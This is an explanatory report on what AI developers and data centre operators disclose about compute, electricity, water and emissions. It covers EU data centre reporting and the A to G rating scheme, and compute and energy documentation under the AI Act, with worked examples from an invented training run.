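# What AI developers should disclose about their infrastructure, and how to standardize it

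## What is AI infrastructure, and how is it measured?

AI infrastructure is the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, along with the buildings, power supply and cooling that keep those chips working. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta now depend on sites so large that neighbours, electricity companies and governments want to know how much computing a site does, how much electricity and water it uses, and sometimes where it is. Companies must by law report some of these figures and choose to publish others, but outsiders have to estimate many of the rest.

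The basic component of AI infrastructure is the accelerator, a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, though Google and Amazon design their own chips. Manufacturers mount accelerators in servers, commonly four or eight to a server, alongside ordinary processors, memory and network connections. A cluster is a group of servers on a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. A data centre houses the servers and supplies them with power and cooling.

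What counts as one data centre is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites through satellite images and building permits, treats a group of buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators instead report separate figures for each data centre on a campus.

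Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre in operation is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The ranking changes quickly. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed an Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with 1,037 MW. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide in 2025, and projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand.

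### Who owns the machines

AI developers don't have to own any of this equipment. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangements. Some AI companies run their own data centres. Others have close partnerships with hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the few companies that run computing at the largest scale for themselves and for customers. Many rent computing time because building has such a high upfront cost. For example, Oracle owns the site at Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, and Amazon owns the one at New Carlisle that serves Anthropic. Several companies can also share a site. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI owns the chips and shares them with Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

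EU law distinguishes three types of data centre. An enterprise data centre serves only the company that operates it. In a colocation data centre, the operator sells space, power and cooling, and customers install and manage their own servers. In a co-hosting data centre, the operator also supplies the servers and customers run their software on them, which is close to what most people mean by the cloud. The European Commission requires the operator to report in all three cases, and the reporting form includes the names of the owner and the operator but not those of the customers. A developer that rents its computing may therefore use most of a data centre's electricity without being named in the report.

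The European Commission (2025) expects the company that places an AI model on the EU market to estimate the computation used to train it, regardless of who owns the chips. If the company rents them, it knows which model used the electricity, but another company has the meter readings.

Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to help close that gap. They argue that cloud companies could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model, and how much computing the job has used, from billing records and basic technical data that they largely have already. Without access to the customer's code and data, the companies could not learn more detailed facts, such as which data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to developers that supply their own computing, so that no company could avoid them by moving the work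 in-house.

### Counting computation

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is the rate of computation, as speed is the rate of travel. The two units are easy to confuse because chip makers often write the rate as "FLOPS".

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the peak speed of the H100, a widely used GPU, at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. The chip's maker, NVIDIA, advertises double these speeds, assuming the chip can skip half of the calculations.

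Training compute is the total number of FLOP that count towards making a model, and which steps ought to count is a matter of dispute. For the arithmetic itself the European Commission offers a simple formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the length of the training run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilization, the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. Utilization stays well below 100% because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. According to Erben and colleagues, utilization is usually 20% to 60% for language models, and training runs for the most advanced systems usually last two to four months.

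An invented training run, with round numbers inside those ranges, shows how the quantities fit together. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 accelerators with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), at 40% utilization:

20,000 × 7,776,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.40 ≈ 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The inputs are illustrative and don't describe a real model. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

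The total depends heavily on utilization and number format. At 20% utilization the same chips would do 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 90 days, and at 60% they would do 1.9 × 10²⁶, three times as much. Using 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers halves the chips' peak speed and therefore the total, because the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%.

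### Electricity, water and emissions

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts, kilowatts or megawatts. Energy is the amount it uses over time. A machine that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh), and a million MWh equal one terawatt-hour (TWh).

Power figures grow as they include more equipment. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, the network switches and the storage, for a total of nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The example rounds this up to 1.4 kilowatts, so its 20,000 accelerators draw 28 MW. This is the IT power, which covers all the computing equipment but not cooling.

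Companies do not always make clear which layer they are referring to. SpaceX told investors that the first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to mean the servers alone, and estimates the cluster's IT power at 239 MW.

The step from IT power to the whole building is power usage effectiveness, or PUE: the facility's total energy divided by the energy of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every MWh that reaches the servers comes with another 0.2 MWh for cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical system. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the example run therefore uses

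28 MW × 2,160 hours × 1.2 ≈ 72,600 MWh

The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates an average PUE of 1.45 for all US data centres in 2024 and about 1.145 for those that serve AI equipment. At a PUE of 1.45, the same run would use 87,700 MWh. PUE is normally an average over a year. Epoch AI also uses a peak PUE, the ratio when the site is running at full load, which is the relevant figure for sizing a grid connection.

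The 72,600 MWh figure is an overestimate because the calculation assumes every machine draws its full allotment of power for all 90 days. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws about 20% of its rated power, and Epoch AI finds that large AI sites typically draw an average of 60% to 80% of their capacity. At that rate, the computing equipment at a site with 1,246 MW of IT power would use about 6.5 to 8.7 TWh a year, so capacity alone is not enough to calculate a site's energy use.

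Smith and colleagues assume 80% utilization for training servers, which is compatible with the 40% in the example because they define utilization differently. They treat a server as almost fully utilized while it is training, however far it falls short of its peak FLOP/s, so their percentage is closer to the share of time a server spends training.

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a facility uses per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. EU operators use cubic metres per MWh, which gives the same number. The example run uses about 60,500 MWh of computing energy before the PUE multiplier. At a WUE of 0.5, again an invented figure, it would need about 30 million litres. The EU's measure counts water that enters the data centre, but not water that power stations use to generate its electricity.

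There are two ways to count carbon emissions. A location-based figure multiplies the electricity used by the average emissions of the local grid. On a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the example run causes about 29,000 tonnes. A market-based figure is based on the company's contracts. If the operator buys enough renewable energy certificates to cover all 72,600 MWh, it can report zero emissions, even if the same power stations supply the building as before. Certificates count in full towards the EU's renewable energy indicator, along with long-term purchase contracts and power generated on site.

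### Who wants the figures

Local communities and grid planners care about individual sites. Residents worry about electricity prices and water supply. Planners need to know a site's peak load on the grid and when it will occur, so annual totals help them little. The IEA notes that data centres often request a larger connection than they need at first and add servers over time, which leaves the real peak uncertain. If power companies build for demand that comes late or never, other customers may pay for it. AI sites are also harder to plan for because their server load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second.

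Climate policy needs national and global totals, with the same definitions everywhere, much more than it needs the identity of each building. Even the totals are patchy. *In focus* (2025), a European Commission article on data centres, uses an outside estimate of 70 TWh for EU consumption in 2024 because officials had no precise data. The IEA projects that emissions associated with data centres will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the power sector's total.

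People who oversee AI safety are mainly interested in the model, and the measure they rely on most is training compute, the amount of computation used to train it. Erben and colleagues explain that more training compute has generally produced more capable models, that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that outsiders can in principle check it. It also tracks cost, which directs attention to the companies with the most resources. However, Erben and colleagues warn that the link with capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain some of their ability from extra computation each time someone uses them.

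Electricity use is a poor substitute for this figure. In the example, 72,600 MWh could correspond to 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or three times as many, depending on utilization. A whole site's consumption is even harder to interpret. Colossus 2 has enough IT power for about 44 such runs at once, and no one can tell from its total load how much of the site is training a new model and how much is answering customers' questions.

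## What must data centres in the EU report?

In the EU, the operator of any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of computing equipment must report the site's energy, water, waste heat and computing capacity every year. That threshold is low for AI, since about 360 accelerators would reach it at 1.4 kW each, the figure in the invented training run. So far the public has seen only national and EU totals and averages from these reports. A rating scheme proposed by the European Commission in September 2026 would give each site a public label with letter grades.

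### The directive and the regulation

The reporting duty comes from Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive, the EU's general law on saving energy, which the EU revised in 2023. Article 12 requires governments to write into national law that data centre owners and operators must publish a list of facts about each site, except anything that trade-secret law protects. The European Commission must also run an EU database of this information and build a rating scheme on it, so that people can compare data centres and companies have a reason to design better ones.

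The Commission set out the details in Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which it adopted in March 2024. A delegated regulation is a set of technical rules that the Commission writes under powers from an existing law, and it applies directly in every member state. This one specifies the items to report, their units and the measurement methods, most of which come from EN 50600, a family of European standards for data centres. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024. Since 2025, reports have been due every 15 May, and each covers the previous calendar year. Operators report through a national scheme if their country has one, and otherwise directly to the European database.

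In the first reporting round, the European Commission let operators leave out most of the important figures, including total energy, water and renewable energy, if they explained the technical reason. In the first two rounds, it let colocation operators, whose customers own the servers, report computing capacity for only part of the building. May 2026 was the first deadline without either exception.

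### What goes into the report

| Subject | What the operator reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, owner, operator, municipality, type of data centre, opening date, level of backup for power and cooling | Number of sites, by size |
| Size | Installed IT power, total floor area, floor area of the computer rooms | Total IT power |
| Energy | Total energy, energy from backup generators, energy of the computing equipment, services and battery capacity offered to the grid | Total energy, average PUE |
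| Water | All water entering the site, drinking water separately | Total water, average WUE |
| Heat and cooling | Heat reused off site, temperature of the waste heat, air temperature setting, refrigerants, local need for cooling | Average share of energy reused as heat |
| Renewable energy | Amounts from certificates, long-term purchase contracts and generation on site | Average renewable share |
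| Computing | Server capacity, storage capacity in petabytes | Nothing |
| Data traffic | Network capacity and data volume, in and out | Nothing |

Entries for individual sites stay confidential between the operator, the Commission and the national government. The public averages are weighted by energy use, so the largest sites dominate them. Within a country, an average for one type or size of data centre is published only if at least three sites supplied figures.

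The regulation requires operators to meter total energy where power enters the site and to include fuel as well as electricity in the total. They must meter computing energy at the uninterruptible power system (UPS), the battery equipment that provides backup electricity during a power cut. Heat counts as reused only if someone outside the site uses it, so warming the operator's own on-site offices does not count. Operators must keep a record of their meters and measuring points for ten years.

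Installed IT power is defined more loosely. It normally means the total rated power of all the servers, storage and network equipment in the building. Operators who cannot work that out may instead report the load that the building's power and cooling systems can support, as long as they state which figure they are reporting. In a half-empty building, that load could be double the rated power of the equipment, and both kinds of figure go into the same national total.

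### Whether the server figure captures AI chips

Server capacity is the item closest to a measure of compute. To calculate it, operators add up each server's score on the Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT), a benchmark that tests a server's ordinary processors, memory and storage. They can take the score from the manufacturer's declaration, estimate it from similar machines, or look it up in a table organised by the part number of the server's central processor. The regulation does not mention accelerators.

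Accelerators do nearly all the calculation in an AI server, but an operator who used the table would look up the central processors, and could enter the same score for a server with eight accelerators as for one with none. The regulation also accepts "equivalent" measures, which might allow a score that includes accelerators, but it gives no method for producing one. Two operators with identical machines could therefore report different numbers, and neither number would convert into FLOP/s.

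The duty also covers only servers installed since the regulation took effect, on 6 June 2024 according to the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA). The cut-off matters little for AI sites, because most of their hardware is newer. More seriously, even a complete score would describe the wrong part of the machine for measuring AI activity. Installed IT power and computing energy are therefore the best indicators of AI activity in the database, though they are a poor substitute for a count of FLOP.

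### The A to G label

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission adopted the second phase, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The database will generate each site's label automatically from the operator's yearly report. The law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* describes the draft of 2 July 2026, under which the first labels are due by 15 August 2027 and each is valid for a year. Smaller sites, and sites still in design or under construction, may join voluntarily. Sites that support defence or civil protection are exempt.

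Each site gets two letter grades, one for PUE and one for WUE. The cut-offs below come from the European Commission's March 2026 draft (*Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791*, 2026). They are unchanged in the July draft, but the adopted text could still differ in detail.

| Class | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 or below | 0.1 or below |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 | above 0.1, up to 0.2 |
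| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 | above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 | above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 | above 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 |

Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for US data centres serving AI equipment, which would just earn an A on this scale. Their average for all US data centres, 1.45, would earn a D. The invented training run, with a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 0.5, would get a B for energy and a D for water.

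A site's class can change depending on where its computing energy is measured. According to Linklaters, the July draft moves that measurement to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Electricity lost in the wiring before the racks then counts as overhead. Suppose a site takes in 123 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, of which 100 GWh leave the UPS and 97 GWh arrive at the racks. Its PUE is 1.23 (class B) measured at the UPS and 1.27 (class C) measured at the racks. Linklaters expects the change to improve PUE values, but by this arithmetic it would worsen them for sites that now measure at the UPS.

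The March draft would also change WUE to count only freshwater, which would help sites that cool their equipment with seawater. The 2024 formula counts all water entering the site. Linklaters' summary of the July draft still gives total water as the numerator, so it is uncertain which version the classes will use.

The rest of the label in the March draft gives the site's name, operator, type, location, opening date and size category. It also shows the shares of energy from on-site renewables, purchase contracts and certificates, the local need for cooling, whether the site provides services to the grid, and whether its waste heat is ready for reuse. The label shows the operator's PUE class but not the exact PUE. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, also expects the specific data behind the label to remain confidential.

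The size category is the least helpful item for anyone interested in AI. The largest category starts at 10 MW of IT power, so an 11 MW site and a 1,000 MW site would be in the same category. The location would also be less exact than in today's confidential reports, because the March draft replaced the municipality code with one for a statistical region, which typically has 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants. The draft also dropped the requirement to report data traffic.

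Parliament and the Council had two months to object to the regulation, according to *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026), published on the day of adoption. That period ended around 21 November 2026, unless either asked for more time. As of early December, there was no public confirmation that the rules had passed or that either body had objected.

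### How many sites report, and how good the data are

Accounts of compliance contradict each other. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, cites a Commission official who told reporters anonymously that 770 data centres must report and only half did so in 2026. In another account, 770 is the number of sites that did report, which would be 36% of those eligible, with 80% of their data judged reliable. The first account implies that about 385 sites reported in 2026, while the second implies that about 2,140 should be reporting.

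The Commission's own documents fit the second account better. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), by EY, AIT and Borderstep, compares the number of first-round reports from each country with an estimate of how many data centres the country has. Its sources for such background figures included commercial directories like Data Center Map. The Commission therefore had an exact count of the reports it received but only an estimate of the sites that had to report, so a figure as specific as 770 looks more like a count of reports.

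Electricity use also suggests that 2,140 is a more plausible number of sites than 770. The IEA estimates that EU data centres used 68 TWh in 2024, an average draw of about 7.8 GW. That is 3.6 MW per site if there are 2,140 sites, but 10 MW if there are 770. An average of 10 MW seems too high because it is the threshold for the regulation's largest size category, and sites must report from 0.5 MW. This check is rough because smaller sites that don't have to report use some of the electricity.

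The official may still have been right that about half of the eligible sites reported in 2026. Half of 2,140 is about 1,070, well above the first round, but half of 770 is about 385, which would mean that participation had fallen sharply. A published count for 2026 would show which figure is closer.

The 80% figure covers only submitted data. If it refers to individual entries, the first round produced usable data equal to roughly 29% of what full compliance would have yielded (0.36 × 0.80). Many sites may also have left out a figure needed for the main indicators, since the assessors calculated average PUE only from sites that reported both total and computing energy. Operators with good meters and good results probably found it easier to report, so the published averages may make the sector look better than it is.

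Labels will make errors in the submitted data more visible. The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, stresses the need for high-quality data because the label will be public, and suggests that operators publish their own label a year early to prepare for the attention.

### Green certificates

The most prominent criticism of the label concerns guarantees of origin, the EU's renewable energy certificates, each covering one MWh. Mereu reports an objection from the news site EUobserver that a data centre running on coal or gas power at night can buy enough certificates over the year to call itself green.

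A data centre that draws a constant 10 MW, for example, uses 87,600 MWh a year. Under annual matching, it can declare itself 100% renewable if it buys 87,600 certificates from solar farms. If certificates had to match consumption in each quarter-hour, at most 2.5 MWh could count in any one interval and none at night, so solar certificates alone could cover no more than about half of the year's total.

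The March draft would have moved a long way towards the stricter method. Where a country issued precise enough certificates, they had to come from the same quarter-hour and bidding zone (an area with a single wholesale electricity price) as the data centre's electricity use. The generators also had to be no more than ten years old, with an exemption for long-term contracts in place by 15 May 2026. According to Linklaters, the July draft split the indicator in two. Certificates counted in the ordinary figure no longer need to match in time and can come from any connected bidding zone. A second figure on the label covers certificates that meet the stricter conditions on timing and new generators.

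This answers part of the criticism, since a careful reader could compare the two figures. Mereu's claim that certificates could earn a fossil-fuelled site a high rating also goes too far, at least for the drafts, because the letters depend only on PUE and WUE and neither formula includes certificates. However, certificates can inflate the renewable share printed beside the letters, which many readers will think describes the power the site uses.

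Sites in the first round reported an average renewable share of 87%, including certificates, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*.

Companies also object to which energy sources the Commission counts as clean. In July, the news agency Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres* reported that the draft could include nuclear and geothermal energy. The adopted scheme's Low-Emission Energy Factor covers renewables and nuclear but leaves out geothermal energy, clean hydrogen and battery discharge, according to *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026), a statement from the technology trade association CCIA.

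### Climate, water and the efficiency of the servers

CCIA also complains that the Commission applies one scale to Finland and southern Spain, although cooling a building takes much less energy in a cold climate. The label does show the local need for cooling, and a document common to all labels will explain how climate affects PUE. CCIA welcomes the document but notes that it does not change a data centre's letter grade.

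*EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), from ManagEnergy, an EU news service for energy agencies, describes the scheme's aim as making it easier to compare data centres in the same region, where the climate is much the same. But the Commission also wants the label to influence investment and public purchasing across the EU, and Linklaters expects it to affect access to green finance. If an investor compared a Finnish site with a Spanish one, the Finnish site would have an advantage because of its climate. Whether that is unfair depends on the label's purpose, because the advantage reflects a real saving of electricity but is a poor guide to how well the operator runs the building.

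Evaporative cooling uses water to save electricity, so an operator can often improve its energy rating at the expense of its water rating, or vice versa. For example, two hypothetical sites each use 100 GWh of computing energy a year. One uses evaporative cooling and has a PUE of 1.15 and a WUE of 1.1, which earns an A for energy and a G for water. The other avoids evaporation and has a PUE of 1.30 and a WUE of 0.05, which earns a C for energy and an A for water. The first site uses 15 GWh less electricity a year but about 105 million litres more water. Which is better depends on how scarce water is locally and how clean the local grid is, and the ratings reflect neither of these.

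CCIA fears that operators will protect their water grade by using more energy and emitting more carbon. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, an industry initiative, wants a single label that combines all the factors, according to MSP Channel's *Beware unintended consequences*. A combined grade would be easier to read, but someone would have to decide how many litres of water are worth a kilowatt-hour, and the two imaginary sites might get the same letter. Separate grades would keep the trade-off visible. The Commission will consider a combined score when it reviews the scheme, by the end of 2028.

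The label's most important gap for AI is that it ignores the efficiency of the computing equipment, an omission that the Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) pointed out in April. PUE measures the overhead of the building around the servers, and it can get worse when the servers get better. Suppose a site uses 100 GWh for computing and 24 GWh for everything else, which gives it a PUE of 1.24 and a B on the label. The operator installs new servers that do the same work with 80 GWh, and the overhead falls only to 22 GWh. The site now uses 18% less energy in total, but its PUE has risen to 1.28 and its grade drops to a C.

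Here too the Commission has left the matter to the 2028 review, which may add indicators for the performance of computing equipment. The server score in its present form could not measure that performance at AI sites.

### From reporting to limits

The EU scheme so far only requires operators to report, but some countries also set limits. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, passed in 2023, applies to data centres of 300 kW or more, a lower threshold than the EU's. As passed, it requires data centres that opened before July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.5 from July 2027 and 1.3 from July 2030. Those that open later must reach 1.2 and reuse at least 10% of their energy, rising to 20% for those opening from July 2028. From 2027, all must run on renewable electricity, at least in accounting terms. The Netherlands also requires new data centres to have a PUE of 1.2 or less, according to Mereu. EUDCA therefore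 warns operators that knowing the EU rules is not enough to comply.

The Commission now wants minimum standards for the whole EU. Hinterholzer, Hintemann and colleagues, in *Assessment of Next Steps to Promote the Energy Performance and Sustainability*, a follow-up to the report on the first round, worked out options for the Commission. Mereu lists the values under discussion:

- Existing data centres would need a PUE below 1.5 by 2030.
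- New ones would need a design PUE below 1.3, and below 1.4 in practice within three years of operation.
- Water use would be capped at a WUE of 0.4 by 2030.
- Renewable energy would have to cover 100% of consumption by 2030.

Under the draft classes, these limits would rule out classes E, F and G for energy and classes below C for water. The effect of the renewable requirement is harder to judge. If certificates count, the average reporting site is already 87% of the way to meeting it, and operators could buy certificates for the rest.

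A public consultation on the standards closes on 14 December 2026. Mereu expects them to become binding in the second quarter of 2027, but ManagEnergy gives that as the date for the Commission's legislative proposal, which Parliament and the Council would still have to negotiate. The study behind the proposal, described in the European Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres*, began in January 2026 and runs for about 24 months, so the proposal may appear before the study ends.

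The study uses data from the first two reporting rounds, which is a weak basis for setting limits if most eligible sites reported nothing in the first. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for the digital industry, calls standards premature and asks for a phased approach because water use, energy efficiency and heat reuse affect one another. The industry has an interest in delay, but the thin data do justify caution about the exact values. They also justify stricter enforcement of the reporting duty, since the data are thin partly because some operators don't report.

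The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) describes a leaked draft agreement to speed up construction, under which any new environmental commitments would be voluntary.

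## What must model developers tell the EU about compute and energy?

The data centre rules cover buildings in the EU, but many of the largest training runs take place elsewhere. The AI Act, a separate law adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based or trains the model. The company must document how much computation it used for training, how long the training took and how much energy the model consumes. Officials can ask for these figures but must keep them confidential.

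### The legal duty

The duty comes from Article 53 of the Act. It requires each provider, meaning the company that puts a model on the market, to write technical documentation for each model, keep it up to date, and supply it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page also lists a duty to publish a summary, but only of the content of the training data.

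Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of the documentation. Providers must include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from information about the computational resources used.

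A provider can calculate energy from its hardware use. In the example run, 1.8 million accelerator-days came to 60,500 MWh of computing energy. A provider that starts from the FLOP total must also know the utilization. The same 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 40,300 MWh at 60% utilization and 121,000 MWh at 20%, if the chips drew the same power in both cases. Annex XI allows either approach, so an energy figure based on compute could be wrong by a factor of two or three if the provider guesses the utilization badly.

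The duty applies only to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training, takes roughly 10²³ FLOP. The example run used about 1,200 times as much. A weather model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would normally fall outside the definition because it does only one kind of task.

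A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write this documentation, unless the model is in the most advanced class, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. It is voluntary and offers providers a simple way to show that they comply with the Act. The table lists the compute and energy entries from the Model Documentation Form in the code's transparency chapter, with the values that the developer of the example run would give.

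| Entry | Unit and precision | Example run | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, detailed | FLOP, at least two significant figures | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| Training compute, rounded | FLOP, order of magnitude only | 10²⁶ | No | Yes |
| Training time, detailed | Days elapsed and hardware days, at least one significant figure | 90 days; 2 × 10⁶ accelerator-days | Yes | No |
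| Training time, range | Under 1 month, 1–3, 3–6, or over 6 months | 1–3 months | No | Yes |
| Training energy | MWh, at least two significant figures | 7.3 × 10⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| Inference compute on a test task | FLOP, at least two significant figures | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | Yes | Yes |
| Methods behind the compute and energy figures | Short description | | Yes | Yes |

The inference value assumes a hypothetical task in which a model with one trillion parameters generates 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), using about two operations per parameter for each token.

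Companies that build products on the model see none of these entries, but they do learn its approximate size as a range of parameter counts. The AI Office and national authorities must request the information, state their legal basis and purpose, and ask only for items strictly necessary for their work. Providers keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market.

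The AI Office can check the detailed entries against each other. It can estimate compute from accelerator-days, chip speed and a plausible utilization, and independently from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, each of which it can request to two significant figures. National authorities get less detail, and their compute figure is rounded to an order of magnitude, which covers a factor of ten. But their energy figure is precise, and anyone who knew the type of chip could use it to estimate the compute to within a factor of about three.

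Providers must report training energy to two significant figures, but the form does not specify whether that includes cooling, synthetic data generation or other steps outside the main run. For the example run, the answer could range from about 41,500 MWh (computing equipment alone, during the first stage of training) to 72,600 MWh (the whole building, during every stage). Providers must describe their method, so an official who reads the descriptions could see why figures differ. The Commission can also prescribe a common method through a delegated act, and the form relies on these open-ended descriptions until it does.

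A provider may enter "N/A" for energy if a hardware or cloud company withholds information needed for an estimate, but the provider must then say what type of information is missing. This exception suits developers that rent their computing and never see the meter readings. It should be rare, however, because a developer that knows how many chips it rented and for how long can make a rough estimate from published power ratings, as in the example.

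### What the form does not cover

No entry in the table shows how much energy a model uses once customers have it. The inference entry gives the computation for one test task that the provider chooses. According to a footnote to the form, inference energy depends on more than the model, so providers report only the part that depends on the model. This is a fair reason for a benchmark, since the same model would use different amounts of energy on different chips. But nobody can calculate a total from the benchmark without knowing how many tasks customers run.

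A per-token benchmark is particularly unhelpful for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov et al., 2026) describes tests in which reasoning models used on average 30 times more energy than models without reasoning, and some used 150 to 700 times more than their base model. According to the tests, much of the difference came from longer output, with 300 to 800 times as many tokens. If both kinds of model had to generate 100,000 tokens for the form, most of that difference would disappear.

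The legal basis for the inference entry is also open to dispute. The form counts energy used during inference as part of the "energy consumption of the model" in Annex XI. Ebert and colleagues note that this item sits in a paragraph about developing the model, so a provider could argue that it covers only training. A provider that took this view could leave the code, at least for this chapter, and show compliance by other means. That would take more work, because under the guidelines providers outside the code are expected to explain how their own measures meet the law and may receive more requests for information.

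Nobody has to publish any of the figures in the table. The code only encourages signatories to consider whether they could release some of the documentation. Ebert and colleagues object that this leaves researchers, campaign groups and the public without access to the figures, because everyone who can obtain them under the Act must keep them confidential.

The form has no entry for location, water use or carbon emissions. A developer does not have to name the data centre, the owner of the chips or even the country where it trained the model. The AI Office can request additional information when it needs it, so it could ask for the location in a particular case. But it would have no routine way to link a model to a data centre, even inside the EU, because the data centre database does not list each centre's customers.

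Ebert and colleagues compared eleven jurisdictions and found none that requires developers to publish the energy used in inference or where the computing happens. They want the EU to amend Article 53 and its annexes to require both. For location, developers would have to name at least the cloud region that handles queries from each part of the world.

### The threshold for systemic risk

Developers of the largest models must contact the Commission without being asked. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Commission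 can also classify a smaller model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main training run starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. The example cluster performs 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about seven days. Its developer would have to notify the Commission while still planning the run. In the notification, the developer gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the estimate.

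Developers whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting compute, including after release. The Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model. A model that launched with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore cross the threshold if its developer later trained it with another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced even though it passes the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof and must submit evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds 10²⁵, so a developer at 1.2 × 10²⁵ would have an easier case than one at 1.2 × 10²⁶. It does not accept safety measures as a reason to remove a model from the class, because the model still poses the risk that those measures are meant to control. The provider's obligations continue while the Commission decides.

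### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require access to a model for evaluation, order measures to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

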